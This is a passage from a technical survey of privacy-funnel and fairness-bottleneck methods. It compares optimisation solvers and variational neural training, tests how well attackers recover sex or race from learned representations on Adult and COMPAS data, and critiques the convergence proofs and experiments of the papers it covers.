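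In the college example, a solver given enough time would leave the constant encoder, since every small move towards the pairing improves the score. In the two-neighbourhood example from the previous section, it can get stuck. Small changes to a constant encoder there gain at most 0.49 bits about repayment per bit leaked, whereas flagging a few northern borrowers gains 0.54. At β = 1.95, small changes raise the score, so a solver that only lowers it returns to the constant encoder, which scores zero. An encoder that flags 45% of northern borrowers and nobody else scores about −0.0002 bits. The difference is tiny in this case, but it shows that the constant encoder is a local minimum and not the best solution.

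The classic solver for the information bottleneck, an alternating iteration from Tishby and colleagues, has the same weakness. For the three-term objective I(Z;X) + γ I(Z;S) − λ I(Z;Y), setting the slope to zero gives

P(z|x) ∝ P(z) exp{ −λ D(P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|z)) + γ D(P(S|x) ‖ P(S|z)) }.

The solver evaluates the right-hand side with the current encoder, uses the result as the next one, and repeats. Each type moves towards labels whose members have similar outcomes but a different mix of groups. If the current encoder is constant, the exponent is the same for every label, so the iteration returns the encoder unchanged. Makhdoumi and colleagues considered using the bottleneck version of this iteration for the privacy funnel, whose solutions are maxima of the bottleneck objective rather than minima. They decided against it because the iteration is not guaranteed to converge to a maximum or a minimum.

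### Merging labels one pair at a time

Their alternative starts from full release, Z = X, and merges labels. At each step the solver considers every pair of labels whose merger would keep I(Z;X) at or above the required r. It then merges the pair that reduces leakage most. Merging labels i and j, with probabilities p_i and p_j, reduces leakage by

(p_i + p_j) H(S | Z = i or j) − p_i H(S | Z = i) − p_j H(S | Z = j).

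This involves only the two labels being merged, so checking each candidate takes little computation. The solver stops when no permitted merger remains, after at most n − 1 mergers.

Each merger is the best one available at the time, but the final encoder need not be the best overall. Suppose the college knows its task and requires I(Z;Y) ≥ 0.03 instead of a minimum for I(Z;X). Merging any type from group A with any type from group B reduces leakage by half a bit, so the solver may begin by merging types 2 and 3, after which it can no longer reach the pairing. The only remaining merger that reduces leakage and still meets the utility requirement adds type 1 to the same label, leaving type 4 on its own. The resulting encoder leaks 0.31 bits and keeps 0.033 bits about completion, while the pairing leaks nothing and keeps 0.039 bits. Breaking ties in favour of the merger that loses the least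 utility would have led to the pairing here, but no such rule works in general.

Makhdoumi and colleagues tested the method on 1994 US census data, with age and income as the secret and age, sex and education as the data to release. They also ran it in reverse, to maximize leakage for a given I(Z;X). The gap between the two curves indicates how much more a carelessly chosen encoder could leak. Both versions are greedy and can miss the optimum, so the true gap is at least as wide.

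*A Submodularity-based Agglomerative Clustering Algorithm for the Privacy Funnel* (2019) lets the solver merge any subset of labels in one step, which helps when three labels are worth merging together but no two of them are. It compares this method with pairwise merging on Hungarian heart-disease records.

Both methods produce only deterministic encoders. The best independent encoder in Rassouli and Gündüz's four-value example is random, so no merging solver can find it.

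### Splitting the objective in two

Splitting methods can search over random encoders as well. They divide the objective into two parts, F and G, and give each part its own variables, p and q. A linear equation Ap = Bq says how the two sets of variables should agree. The solver works with

F(p) + G(q) + ν·(Ap − Bq) + (c/2) ‖Ap − Bq‖²,

in which c is a penalty on disagreement and ν is a vector of multipliers. The alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM, minimises this over one set of variables, then over the other, and then adds c(Ap − Bq) to ν. If a disagreement persists, ν keeps growing and makes it more expensive.

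Huang and El Gamal (2021), in *A Provably Convergent Information Bottleneck Solution via ADMM*, applied the method to the plain bottleneck, which has no S. They let p be the label frequencies P(z) and q the encoder, and split the objective as

I(Z;X) − λ I(Z;Y) = (1 − λ) H(Z) + [λ H(Z|Y) − H(Z|X)].

When λ is above 1, the first part is strongly convex in the label frequencies, which helps offset the second part's non-convexity. The solver also penalises large changes in P(z) between steps. The convergence proof assumes that every outcome is possible for every type and that Z has as many values as Y.

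The proof concludes that the solver's label frequencies approach those at any stationary point. This seems too strong, because constant encoders are stationary whatever their label frequencies, and the solver cannot approach all of them. The result therefore needs a different argument, which a later paper supplies.

That paper, Huang, El Gamal and El Gamal (2022), in *A Linearly Convergent Douglas-Rachford Splitting Solver for Markovian Information-Theoretic Optimization Problems*, also covers the privacy funnel. It minimises b I(Z;S) − I(Z;X), where b is 1/β. Here p holds the probabilities P(z|s) and q is again the encoder:

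F(p) = −b H(Z|S),  G(q) = (b − 1) H(Z) + H(Z|X).

The equation p = Bq says that P(z|s) must be the average of P(z|x) over the members of group s. Each round has four steps:

1. Minimise over p with q fixed.
2. Subtract (1 − κ)c(p − Bq) from ν.
3. Minimise over q with p fixed.
4. Add c(p − Bq) to ν.

The number κ controls how strongly the solver corrects disagreements. At κ = 1 the second step has no effect and the method is ADMM, while other values give the more general Douglas-Rachford splitting.

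Huang and colleagues prove that the solver converges to a stationary point and that the error shrinks geometrically once the solver is close. The proof requires κ below 2, a full-rank matrix B, probabilities that stay above some ε > 0, and a large enough penalty c. The required c grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, so nearly deterministic encoders need a very large penalty, which tends to shorten the steps.

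One test used medical records of 299 heart-failure patients. The secret S combined sex and whether the patient died, giving four values, and X combined four yes-or-no conditions, giving 16. The solver found encoders with leakage close to zero, as expected when X has more values than S. Over much of the range, they also leaked less than encoders found by pairwise merging. But the table of S and X has 64 cells, with fewer than five patients per cell on average, so an encoder with no leakage according to this table may still leak in the wider patient population.

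They also counted how many of 2,000 runs converged at each of several penalties. At κ = 2, 80% of runs converged with a smaller penalty than at κ = 1.618, which they describe as agreeing with the theory. However, their theorem for the funnel excludes κ = 2, and the penalty it requires goes to infinity as κ approaches 2. The faster setting, κ = 2, may well still be the better choice in practice.

### Using the difference of convex functions

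Huang and El Gamal (2024), in *An Efficient Difference-of-Convex Solver for Privacy Funnel*, describe the earlier splitting solver as slow and use the shape of the objective directly. Written for a general target Y, their split is

I(Z;S) − β I(Z;Y) = f − g, with f = −H(Z|S) and g = −H(Z) + β I(Z;Y).

Both f and g are convex in the encoder. At each step the solver replaces g with its tangent at the current encoder and minimises f minus the tangent, which is a convex problem. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so f minus the tangent is never below the true objective, f − g, and the two are equal at the current encoder. Any encoder that lowers f minus the tangent therefore lowers the true objective by at least as much, so the true objective never rises from one step to the next. The method also has no penalty c to tune.

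In the college example, a single exact step reaches the pairing from an encoder that outputs "high" 51% of the time for types 1 and 3 and 49% of the time for types 2 and 4. The tangent favours "high" for the stronger type in each group and "low" for the weaker one, however small the initial difference, and f is lowest when half of each group receives each label. The pairing satisfies both conditions. If the initial encoder is exactly constant, the tangent gives no direction and the solver can stay where it is.

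The published solver approximates these steps. For the funnel, setting the slope to zero gives

Σ_s P(s|x) log P(z|s) = log P_k(z) + β log [P_k(z|x) / P_k(z)],

where k marks the current encoder. The solver first finds P(z|s) from these equations by least squares, since with more types than groups they usually have no exact solution. It then looks for an encoder that produces this P(z|s). Many encoders may do so, and the solver chooses one by a regression that penalises either large or numerous non-zero probabilities.

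The theorem guarantees only that the label frequencies P(z) converge, which cannot distinguish the pairing from a coin flip because both have the same label frequencies. The main argument also assumes exact steps. Huang and El Gamal extend it to approximate steps by arguing that each regression is a convex problem, but the exact solution to a regression can still differ from the exact step.

Their test with a known distribution has three equally likely values of X and three of S. The first value of X indicates the first group with 90% probability and the second value indicates the second group with 82%. The third is ambiguous, with 55% for the third group and 40% for the first. The matrix P(S|X) is invertible, so every informative encoder must leak something. Merging solvers can choose from only five encoders:

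| Encoder | I(Z;X) (bits) | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Merge first and second values | 0.918 | 0.233 |
| Merge second and third values | 0.918 | 0.319 |
| Merge first and third values | 0.918 | 0.508 |
| Full release | 1.585 | 0.655 |

Huang and El Gamal ran their solver from random starts, ten times for each combination of 16 values of β between 0.1 and 10 and 16 strengths of the regression penalty. The solver matched the merging solvers' results and found many encoders in between. They highlight one that keeps about 1 bit about X and leaks about 0.3 bits.

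A designer can get some of those intermediate results without a solver by releasing the full value of X 12% of the time, merging the first two values the rest of the time, and attaching a flag that shows which rule applied. This keeps 1 bit about X and leaks 0.285 bits, about the same as the highlighted encoder. A fairer test would measure how far a solver can reduce leakage below that of such mixtures, as well as how many points it finds between the merged encoders.

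Half of the β values in the test were also above 1. The earlier conversion of the funnel showed that, at those values, the objective rewards leakage and full release is optimal. Any partial encoder the solver returned there was at best a stationary point, not an optimum.

### Zero leakage as a linear constraint

I(Z;S) is a complicated function of the encoder, but the requirement that it equal zero is simple:

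Σ_x P(z|x) [P(x|s) − P(x)] = 0 for every z and s.

The zero-leakage condition is linear in the encoder. Zhong and colleagues add it as a set of equations to the 2021 split of the bottleneck and minimise I(Z;X) − λ I(Z;Y) subject to them. The designer then does not need to search for a leakage penalty large enough to remove the leakage.

Ordinary ADMM proofs do not apply, partly because the new equations are redundant. Averaged over the groups, their left-hand sides always sum to zero. The standard argument uses changes in the encoder to limit changes in the multipliers ν, and redundant equations break that link. Zhong and colleagues therefore make old multipliers fade by a small fraction τ:

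- p minimises F(p) + (1 − τ)ν·(Ap − Bq) + (c/2) ‖Ap − Bq‖².
- q minimises G(q) + (1 − τ)ν·(Ap − Bq) + (c/2) ‖Ap − Bq‖² + (w/2) ‖q − q_old‖².
- ν becomes (1 − τ)ν + c(Ap − Bq).

The last term in the second line, with weight w, penalizes large changes to the encoder. The fading restores enough control over ν for a proof, but it leaves a small error in the constraint. Once ν stops changing, the third line gives Ap − Bq = τν/c, which is generally not zero.

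The theory therefore guarantees only approximately zero leakage, but leakage depends on the square of the error. If two labels are equally common overall and each group's label frequencies are off by 0.001, the leakage is about 0.000003 bits. A smaller τ reduces the error, but the proof then requires w to grow roughly as 1/τ². Going from τ = 0.1 to τ = 0.01 makes the required w more than a hundred times larger and the steps correspondingly shorter. It would probably be easier to stop at a moderate τ and then find the nearest encoder that satisfies the equations exactly, which is a standard convex problem.

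Zhong and colleagues prove the strongest convergence result of any solver here. The total distance their solver travels is finite, so the whole sequence of encoders approaches a single limit. Shrinking steps alone would not guarantee this, because the solver could still drift among several stationary points. The proof relies on the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat a function can be near a stationary point. The slope must be at least a constant times the difference between the function's current value and its value at the stationary point, raised to some power θ. If θ is between 0 and ½, the error shrinks geometrically. At θ = ¾, the bound on the distance to the limit falls only as the inverse square root of the number of steps, so each further decimal digit of guaranteed accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps. The paper does not determine θ for this problem, so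 a user cannot know the rate in advance.

All of this assumes that every probability P(z|x) stays above some positive constant throughout the run. Deterministic encoders, including the pairing, violate this assumption. The compression term does keep the best encoder's probabilities above zero at any finite λ, because I(Z;X) becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero. But the smallest probability falls quickly as λ grows. In the college example, it is about 3% for the best two-label encoder at λ = 30 and about 0.0005% at λ = 100. The proof requires a larger w as this probability shrinks, so it is least informative about the encoders closest to the pairing, which are the most useful ones. A designer could satisfy the assumption by forbidding probabilities below 1%. The pairing's utility would then fall from 0.0393 to 0.0377 bits, which seems a small loss.

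Zhong and colleagues tested the solver on the four-type distribution behind the college example, with two labels. As the size limit rose, its utility approached the known maximum for zero leakage, while leakage stayed at the level of rounding error. Three ordinary bottleneck solvers achieved slightly higher utility, but over most of the range they leaked about as much information about the group as they kept about the outcome.

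The test confirms that the method works on a problem with a known answer, but does not show how well it works with hundreds of types. The experiments also used gradient descent, which solved each step only approximately. For approximate steps, the paper proves the weaker result that encoders the solver keeps returning to are approximately stationary, provided the errors shrink fast enough. Its proof that the solver converges to a single limit does not cover approximate steps.

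### What restarts and sweeps can fix

These proofs don't establish that the limit is the best encoder, or even a useful one, since a constant encoder is consistent with all of them. The usual remedy is to run the solver from many random starts and keep the best result. Huang and El Gamal used 1,000 starts for each weight in their 2021 bottleneck experiments. *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion* (2026) also uses this remedy, with an alternating iteration for a related privacy problem, to make finding the global minimum more likely.

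If one start in ten leads to the best encoder, running the algorithm from 44 starts will find it with 99% probability. But nobody knows the proportion in advance, and it may be far smaller in a large problem. The hardness result also means that a reasonable number of quick runs can't be enough for every funnel unless a randomised algorithm can solve NP-hard problems quickly, which almost no computer scientist expects.

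A sweep over β or λ is meant to trace the whole trade-off, but it can also expose a poor result if a run at one weight leaks more and keeps less than a run at another. It can't expose a failure that all the runs share. On the three-by-three distribution, Huang and colleagues combined 20 weights with ten random starts each, and their Douglas-Rachford solver still settled on a local minimum near I(Z;X) = 0.9 bits.

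The range of weights matters too. Zhong and colleagues exclude λ ≤ 1, where a constant encoder is always optimal because I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(Z;X). In the college example with zero leakage, the constant encoder remains optimal until λ reaches about 18.5. A designer who tried only weights from 1 to 10 would find no useful encoder and might wrongly conclude that none exists. Even within the right range, the best bottleneck encoder changes abruptly at certain weights, and according to the 2021 paper, existing solvers become much slower near them.

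A bound that does not depend on the solver gives better evidence. The ceiling ε + I(X;Y|S) from the previous section limits how far any other encoder could improve on the solver's result. For the funnel, Bruno and Vaccaro's inequality gives a minimum leakage of r − H(X|S). In the three-by-three example with r = 1, that minimum is 0.07 bits, well below the 0.285 bits that the simple mixture leaks, so the bound does not show whether a better encoder exists. *Bottleneck Problems* derives exact formulas for some simple distributions, and these distributions are good test cases for a new solver.

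A designer can also replace the problem with one that a solver can handle reliably. *An Algorithm for Enhancing Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in the Privacy Funnel* (2024) describes an existing approach that replaces mutual information with a limit on how much any released value may change the probability of any secret. That limit is easier to optimise under but stricter than necessary, so the encoder leaks less than the designer allows and loses utility. The paper proposes a limit of intermediate strictness, which averages over the secrets for each released value, and a heuristic that uses more of the allowed leakage.

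## Learning the encoder from samples with variational bounds

The solvers in the previous section start from a table of the joint distribution of X, S and Y, which real datasets do not include. The Adult census file has 45,222 records with 15 columns each, and most possible combinations of attributes such as age, occupation and working hours never occur in it. Designers instead use neural networks for the encoder and replace each information term with a variational bound, an upper or lower limit that they can compute because it uses a fitted distribution in place of an unknown one.

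Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues did this for the conditional fairness bottleneck. Its working form was

I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y|S),

where β now stands for λ + 1.

### From the objective to a loss

I(Z;X) is the average of log[P(z|x)/P(z)]. The encoder gives P(z|x), but P(z) is an average over the whole population, which is usually too hard to compute. The designer therefore chooses a reference distribution q(z), typically a standard normal curve in each dimension, and measures how far each person's P(Z|x) lies from it. On average this distance is

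E[D(P(Z|X) ‖ q(Z))] = I(Z;X) + D(P(Z) ‖ q(Z)).

Relative entropy is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on I(Z;X). The bound is exact when q is the true distribution of Z.

The reward is I(Z;Y|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|Z,S). No encoder can change H(Y|S), but H(Y|Z,S) depends on the unknown P(y|z,s). A second network, the decoder, takes both z and s and outputs a probability q(y|z,s) for each outcome. Its average log loss is

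E[−log q(Y|Z,S)] = H(Y|Z,S) + E[D(P(Y|Z,S) ‖ q(Y|Z,S))].

The log loss is therefore at least H(Y|Z,S), and H(Y|S) minus the log loss is a lower bound on the reward.

The objective adds the size term and subtracts the reward, so an upper bound on one and a lower bound on the other combine into an upper bound on the whole. Without the constant H(Y|S), the loss for one person is

D(P(Z|x) ‖ q(Z)) − β log q(y|z,s),

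and training minimises its average over the data.

### The training procedure

In the experiments the encoder adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to a vector of means μ(x), which a network computes from x. With a standard normal reference, the size term has an exact formula in nats:

½ Σ_j [μ_j(x)² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²].

It is zero when every mean is 0 and σ is 1, so that Z is pure noise. It grows as the means move away from zero or as σ shrinks towards zero. Training then repeats these steps:

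1. Draw a batch of people from the training data, with x, s and y for each.
2. Feed x alone to the encoder network to get μ(x).
3. Draw standard normal noise e and set z = μ(x) + σe.
4. Compute the size term from the formula.
5. Feed z and s to the decoder and take −log of the probability it gives to the recorded y.
6. Add β times this log loss to the size term, and average over the batch.
7. Change the encoder, σ and the decoder together by a small step that lowers the average.

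Step 3 draws the noise separately so that z is a smooth function of the encoder's weights. The gradient of the decoder's log loss can then pass back into the encoder. One noise draw per person is usually enough. For the Adult dataset, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used a two-dimensional Z and one hidden layer of 100 units in each network. They trained in batches of 1,024 people for 150 passes through the data, and repeated the training for values of β from 1 to 50.

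After training, the trusted party can discard the decoder and release z. Encoding a new person requires only x, which satisfies the Markov condition. An ordinary variational information bottleneck has the same loss, except that its decoder is q(y|z), so a designer with code for one only has to add S to the decoder's inputs.

### Why the decoder receives S

The college example shows what the extra input changes. The table gives the lowest log loss, in bits, that any decoder could reach for each encoder.

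| Encoder | Size, I(Z;X) | Log loss without S | Log loss with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.8113 | 0.8016 |
| Group only | 1 | 0.8016 | 0.8016 |
| Pairing | 1 | 0.7720 | 0.7608 |
| Crossing | 1 | 0.8113 | 0.7608 |
| Full type | 2 | 0.7608 | 0.7608 |

Adding the group to the pairing increases the size term by one bit. If the decoder does not receive S, this also lowers the log loss by 0.0112 bits, which outweighs the extra bit when β is large enough. If the decoder does receive S, the log loss does not change, so adding the group makes the objective worse at any β.

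This removes the reward for sending the group itself, but useful detail can still carry group information. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, the neighbourhood helps to predict repayment within each group and is also correlated with the group. Releasing it adds 0.0138 bits of reward and one bit of size, so it beats releasing nothing once β exceeds about 72, and it leaks 0.029 bits about the group. The method also depends on training to discard what the decoder doesn't need. Machado de Freitas and Geiger call it debatable whether giving S to the decoder is enough to ensure this.

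The pairing and the crossing tie in the last column, as they did under the exact objective, so training could settle on the crossing, which is useless to a recipient who doesn't know the group. Machado de Freitas and Geiger make the general argument by comparing two problems, one that minimises leakage subject to H(Y|Z,S) ≤ ε and one that minimises it subject to H(Y|Z) ≤ ε. Knowing S can't increase uncertainty about Y, so every encoder that meets the second limit also meets the first. The minimum leakage in the first problem is therefore no higher than in the second, but the resulting Z may predict Y poorly without S.

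An organisation that keeps the decoder and makes the decisions itself can also enter a false value of S. Machado de Freitas and Geiger tried reversing each person's recorded group and, separately, entering S = ½ for everyone. The best choice varied between datasets, but S = ½ seemed to reduce the demographic-parity gap consistently, with about the same accuracy as entering the true group. Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory's *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2025), a summary of the journal version, repeats the finding that changing S this way improves fairness without losing predictive performance.

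If the decoder's output at ½ lies midway between its outputs for the two groups, the pairing gives everyone marked "high" a 35% chance of finishing and everyone marked "low" a 15% chance, while the crossing gives everyone a 25% chance. However, the decoder was trained only on the values 0 and 1, so its output at ½ may not lie midway.

### Earlier designs and other bounds

Louizos and colleagues had already given S to a decoder in 2015, in the variational fair autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks that compress the input and then rebuild it. In the version without a known task, the decoder rebuilds x from z and s, and the loss is

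D(P(Z|x,s) ‖ q(Z)) − log q(x|z,s) + δ · MMD.

The last term, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart the two groups' distributions of Z are by comparing the groups' averages for many functions of Z. Unlike the conditional fairness bottleneck, this design also gives S to the encoder, so encoding a new person requires knowing that person's group. Another problem, raised in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, is that the size term has a fixed weight of 1 and the loss does not favor a Z that carries much information about X. If the decoder can model x well without z, training may leave z with little information about x.

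In 2018 Moyer and colleagues published a method that penalises leakage without an adversary, meaning a second network that tries to recover S. It is the deep-learning version of Chechik and Tishby's objective mentioned earlier. The method uses the identity I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S), with an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second. In the notation used here, the loss is

(1 + γ) D(P(Z|x) ‖ q(Z)) − γ log q(x|z,s) − λ log q(y|z).

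One decoder reconstructs x from z and s, and another predicts y from z alone. Because the predictor does not receive S, the reward is I(Z;Y) instead of I(Z;Y|S).

*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* rewards detail within groups, I(Z;X|S), and applies limits set by the user to two bounds on leakage. The first bound, the average of D(P(Z|x,s) ‖ q(Z)), is at least as large as both I(Z;S) and I(Z;X|S), so a tight limit on it also removes detail that the user wants. The second bound comes from a classifier that predicts S from Z, and is valid only if no better classifier exists. During training, the weight on each limit rises while the encoder exceeds it. On the datasets tested, a single training run with this method gave more informative representations than a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights.

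In one run on the Adult dataset, the user's limit was 10 for the guaranteed bound on leakage and 0.1 for the classifier-based estimates. The guaranteed bound ended at 9.95 and the estimated leakage at 0.08. Sex carries at most one bit of information, so a bound of 9.95 does not restrict leakage, and only the limit on the classifier-based estimates kept it low.

The paper describes its framework as strongly convex "in distribution space", meaning over all possible encoder and decoder distributions. It acknowledges that the problem is not convex in the weights of a neural network, and relies on experiments for that case. Even over distributions, the proof shows only that the reconstruction loss is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, and vice versa, which does not imply that it is convex in both together.

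The pairing shows that the reconstruction loss is not jointly convex in the encoder and decoder. A decoder given the group and the label can recover the type exactly, so the loss is zero. It is still zero if "high" and "low" are swapped in both the encoder and the decoder. Averaging the two encoders makes each label equally likely, and averaging the two decoders makes each type in a group equally likely, so the loss at the midpoint is one bit. If the loss were convex, it would be at most zero at that point. The paper's proof that its weighted and limited problems have the same optimum relies on convexity, so the theorem lacks a valid proof.

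**Bit strings.** Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, dropped the noise. Their encoder outputs m numbers between 0 and 1 and rounds each to the nearest bit. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they use a smooth approximation when computing the training step. Because Z is now a function of X, its size I(Z;X) is simply its entropy H(Z). An additional network estimates this entropy by predicting each bit from the bits before it, and its log loss is an upper bound on H(Z). The full loss is

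−log q(x|z,s) + β · (log loss of the bit predictor).

As with the fairness bottleneck, compression removes group information because the decoder already has it. There is no separate penalty on leakage. The encoder and the extra network both lower the loss by making the bits predictable, so their training is not adversarial.

Gitiaux and Rangwala compared bit-string representations with those from a noisy encoder on images of simple shapes and on census, criminal-justice and health records. For a given accuracy in recovering S, bit strings allowed better task predictions on the images and criminal-justice records, and similar ones on the census and health records. A drawback of rounding is that the encoder is deterministic, while the best encoder with zero leakage is sometimes random.

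**Contrastive estimates.** Rebuilding x is hard when records have many dependent columns. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* avoids it by replacing reconstruction with a matching task. For each z, the method takes M people from the same group, including the one who produced z, and trains a score f(x,z) to pick out the right person. The average of

log [ e^{f(x,z)} / ((1/M) Σ_j e^{f(x_j,z)}) ]

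is a lower bound on I(Z;X|S). All M people must come from one group, because otherwise the score could use group membership to narrow the choice, and the method would reward leakage. The estimate can never exceed log M, so it misses some of the detail when Z is very informative.

The paper's objective also rewards I(Z;Y|S), as the fairness bottleneck does. The paper compares methods by training classifiers on each method's representations and plotting the classifiers' accuracy against their demographic-parity gap. A method's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the achievable region that it covers.

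| Method | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| Hard-limits framework, fixed weights | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.182 | 0.191 |

The Heritage Health data cover about 51,000 patients, with nine age bands as the protected attribute. The accuracies are averages over five classifiers, and the parity gaps are the largest of the five. Reporting the largest gap is sensible when a data holder cannot control which classifiers recipients train.

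### The objective and its surrogate

The loss that a designer minimises is a surrogate for the stated objective. For the conditional fairness bottleneck, the derivation above gives the difference exactly. Apart from a constant, the average loss equals

objective + D(P(Z) ‖ q(Z)) + β E[D(P(Y|Z,S) ‖ q(Y|Z,S))].

Both extra terms depend on the encoder, so training can select an encoder with a worse objective value if its Z is distributed more like the reference or is easier for the decoder to use.

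The extra terms can be large. Suppose the pairing encoder places "high" at +1 and "low" at −1 on a line, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The two labels are never confused, so Z carries one bit about X, but the formula for the size term gives 3.3 bits. The other 2.3 bits arise because a single bell curve is a poor fit for two narrow clusters. More noise reduces the size term but makes the labels harder to tell apart. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest more flexible families of distributions as a remedy.

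This is also why two equivalent objectives can give different results in training. For example, rewriting I(Z;S) as I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S) leaves the exact objective unchanged but changes which quantities need bounds, and each bound has its own error. In the college example, the pairing has I(Z;X) = 1 and I(Z;X|S) = 1, so its leakage is zero. If a weak decoder recovers only 0.6 bits of the within-group detail, the same subtraction gives a leakage of 0.4 bits, and training penalises an encoder that leaks nothing about S.

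Moyer and colleagues' method shows this problem especially clearly. Its exact objective is written for one task and penalises every bit of detail within groups. But its loss trains a decoder to reconstruct the input x, and Machado de Freitas and Geiger found that this favours representations that allow good reconstruction. They call the effect an artifact of the bound.

*Controllable Guarantees* compared a reconstruction bound on I(Z;X|S) with a contrastive one. The reconstruction bound kept accuracy high but left a large parity gap, while the contrastive bound reached much lower gaps. The experiments also needed separate weights on I(Z;X) and I(Z;X|S), although the identity gives them equal weight. With unequal weights, the penalty no longer equals the leakage, even if both estimates are perfect.

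The inequalities hold for population averages but can fail on a finite sample. For example, a decoder that memorises its training records can have a log loss below H(Y|Z,S) on them. The loss on held-out people is more reliable, but it still doesn't show the leakage. The fairness-bottleneck loss has no separate term for leakage, so the designer has to measure it afterwards.

### Attacks on the Adult and COMPAS data

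Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues measured it by training attackers to recover sex from Z on Adult. Their best-known comparison uses the version of their method for an unknown task, in which the decoder rebuilds x instead of predicting y:

D(P(Z|x) ‖ q(Z)) − γ log q(x|z,s).

The researchers compared their method with two others, the variational fair autoencoder and a privacy-preserving autoencoder from 2020, which both give S to the encoder. All three methods used networks of the same size. The researchers repeated the test on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, where S records whether a defendant is African American. The ranges in the table cover all the weights they tried.

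| Attack accuracy | Encoder sees only X | Privacy-preserving autoencoder | Variational fair autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.60–0.64 | 0.79–0.93 | 0.81–0.95 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.52–0.56 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.54–0.60 | 0.46–0.62 | 0.45–0.59 |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, while logistic regression can draw only a straight boundary. On COMPAS, a designer who tested only with logistic regression would have seen little difference between the methods, but the forest recovered race almost perfectly from the representations produced by both competing methods.

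The forest's 60% to 64% accuracy on Adult is below the 67% from always guessing "man" because a forest with default settings grows each tree until it fits its training data almost perfectly. If Z contains no information about sex, a single tree in effect copies the label of an arbitrary training record. It therefore predicts "man" 67% of the time, regardless of the person's actual sex, and is right 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time. Voting among many trees moves the predictions towards the majority class, so the forest's accuracy is between 56% and 67%.

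An attacker accuracy below the majority rate therefore isn't evidence of unusually good hiding, and even an accuracy equal to the majority rate, here 67%, doesn't show that nothing leaks. Suppose Z has two equally common values, and 55% of the people with the first value are men, compared with 79% of those with the second. The best guess is "man" for both values, so no attacker can be right more than 67% of the time. Yet a decision rule that accepts only people with the second value would accept 59% of men and 32% of women.

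Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute the competing methods' leakage to encoders that take S as input. The comparison with the privacy-preserving autoencoder nearly isolates this factor, because the autoencoder's loss is otherwise the same. But the explanation is incomplete, because that autoencoder's decoder also receives S. Its loss therefore doesn't reward encoding the group either, and an encoder with access to S can in principle use it to remove group information from X. Access to S makes extra leakage possible, but something in the training must have produced it, and an experiment with only one random seed can't identify the cause.

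A random forest predicted sex correctly 98% of the time from Zemel and colleagues' prototypes and 62% of the time from the conditional fairness bottleneck's representation at β = 17. The parity gap of a forest trained to predict income was 0.16 with the prototypes and 0.08 with the bottleneck. For the comparison with newer methods, the researchers chose β = 1.96 because its results were the most similar to those of the other methods. At that setting, logistic regression on Z had a parity gap and an equalized-odds gap of zero, but its error rates for men and women differed by 0.19. Because the groups' base rates differ by about 0.2, a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone would produce almost the same figures, so this comparison provides little evidence about useful representations.

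### Six thousand models on four datasets

Machado de Freitas and Geiger ran a broader test, training more than 6,000 models on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, a Dutch census, and credit records for 30,000 clients. They ran each configuration with five seeds, each of which also changed the data split. They varied the weights on reconstruction and prediction from 1 to 1,024, then trained logistic regressions and random forests to predict both the outcome and the protected attribute from Z.

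Representations learned with objectives for a known task leaked the least information about the protected attribute, and those learned with privacy funnels leaked more. The conditional fairness bottleneck also had the lowest parity gap on most of the datasets, but its representations reconstructed the input poorly, so they would be of little use for other tasks. The privacy funnel with side information fell in between. It predicted the outcome well, had fairly low parity gaps and preserved much of the input. This ordering is expected from the objectives.

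Machado de Freitas and Geiger matched the architectures and the type of bound as far as they could, and replaced Moyer and colleagues' original implementation with one more like the others. But they were still comparing surrogates, and another choice of bound might change the ranking.

Giving Z more dimensions risked more leakage without much gain in accuracy. One reason they suggest is that their decoder receives S as one more number next to those in z, so S has less influence when z is long.

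The differences between methods were clearest on the larger datasets and hard to see on the small ones, probably in part because of measurement noise. The COMPAS test set holds about 1,200 people, and the attackers trained on four fifths of them and predicted the rest. With only about 250 people to predict, chance alone shifts accuracy by about three percentage points. On an even smaller dataset of 1,000 German credit records, Machado de Freitas and Geiger could not learn useful representations at all. These methods are unlikely to work well for a credit union with a few thousand members unless it has outside data.

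### A 2025 application to graphs

*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* applies the same bounds to networks of people, where links can reveal a person's group even if their features do not. The method uses three views of the network. The first contains only each person's features, the second contains only the links, and the third spreads features along the links so that each person's record also reflects their neighbours. Each view has its own encoder and size term. A shared decoder receives the combined z and S and predicts the outcome.

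Before spreading the features, the method multiplies each person's features by a weight intended to balance the groups. If e is the estimated chance that someone with features x belongs to group 1, members of group 1 get the weight 1/e and everyone else gets 1/(1 − e). The method therefore needs S to encode each person, so the Markov condition no longer holds. The weights may also add group information. If two people from different groups have identical features and e = 0.2, the features are multiplied by 5 for the person in group 1 and by 1.25 for the other. If x already includes S, which the paper describes as typical, an accurate e is always 0 or 1, so every weight is 1 and the weighting has no effect.

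Another term in the loss trains the encoders to match views of the same person, using a task like the contrastive one above. Here the alternatives come from the whole batch instead of from one group, so group membership helps with the match and the loss rewards encoding it. Drawing the alternatives from the person's own group would remove that reward. The paper reports better fairness and accuracy than earlier methods on five datasets, so these effects may be small in practice, but testing this would require an attack that tries to predict group membership from the representations.

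## Learning the encoder against an adversary, and the alternatives

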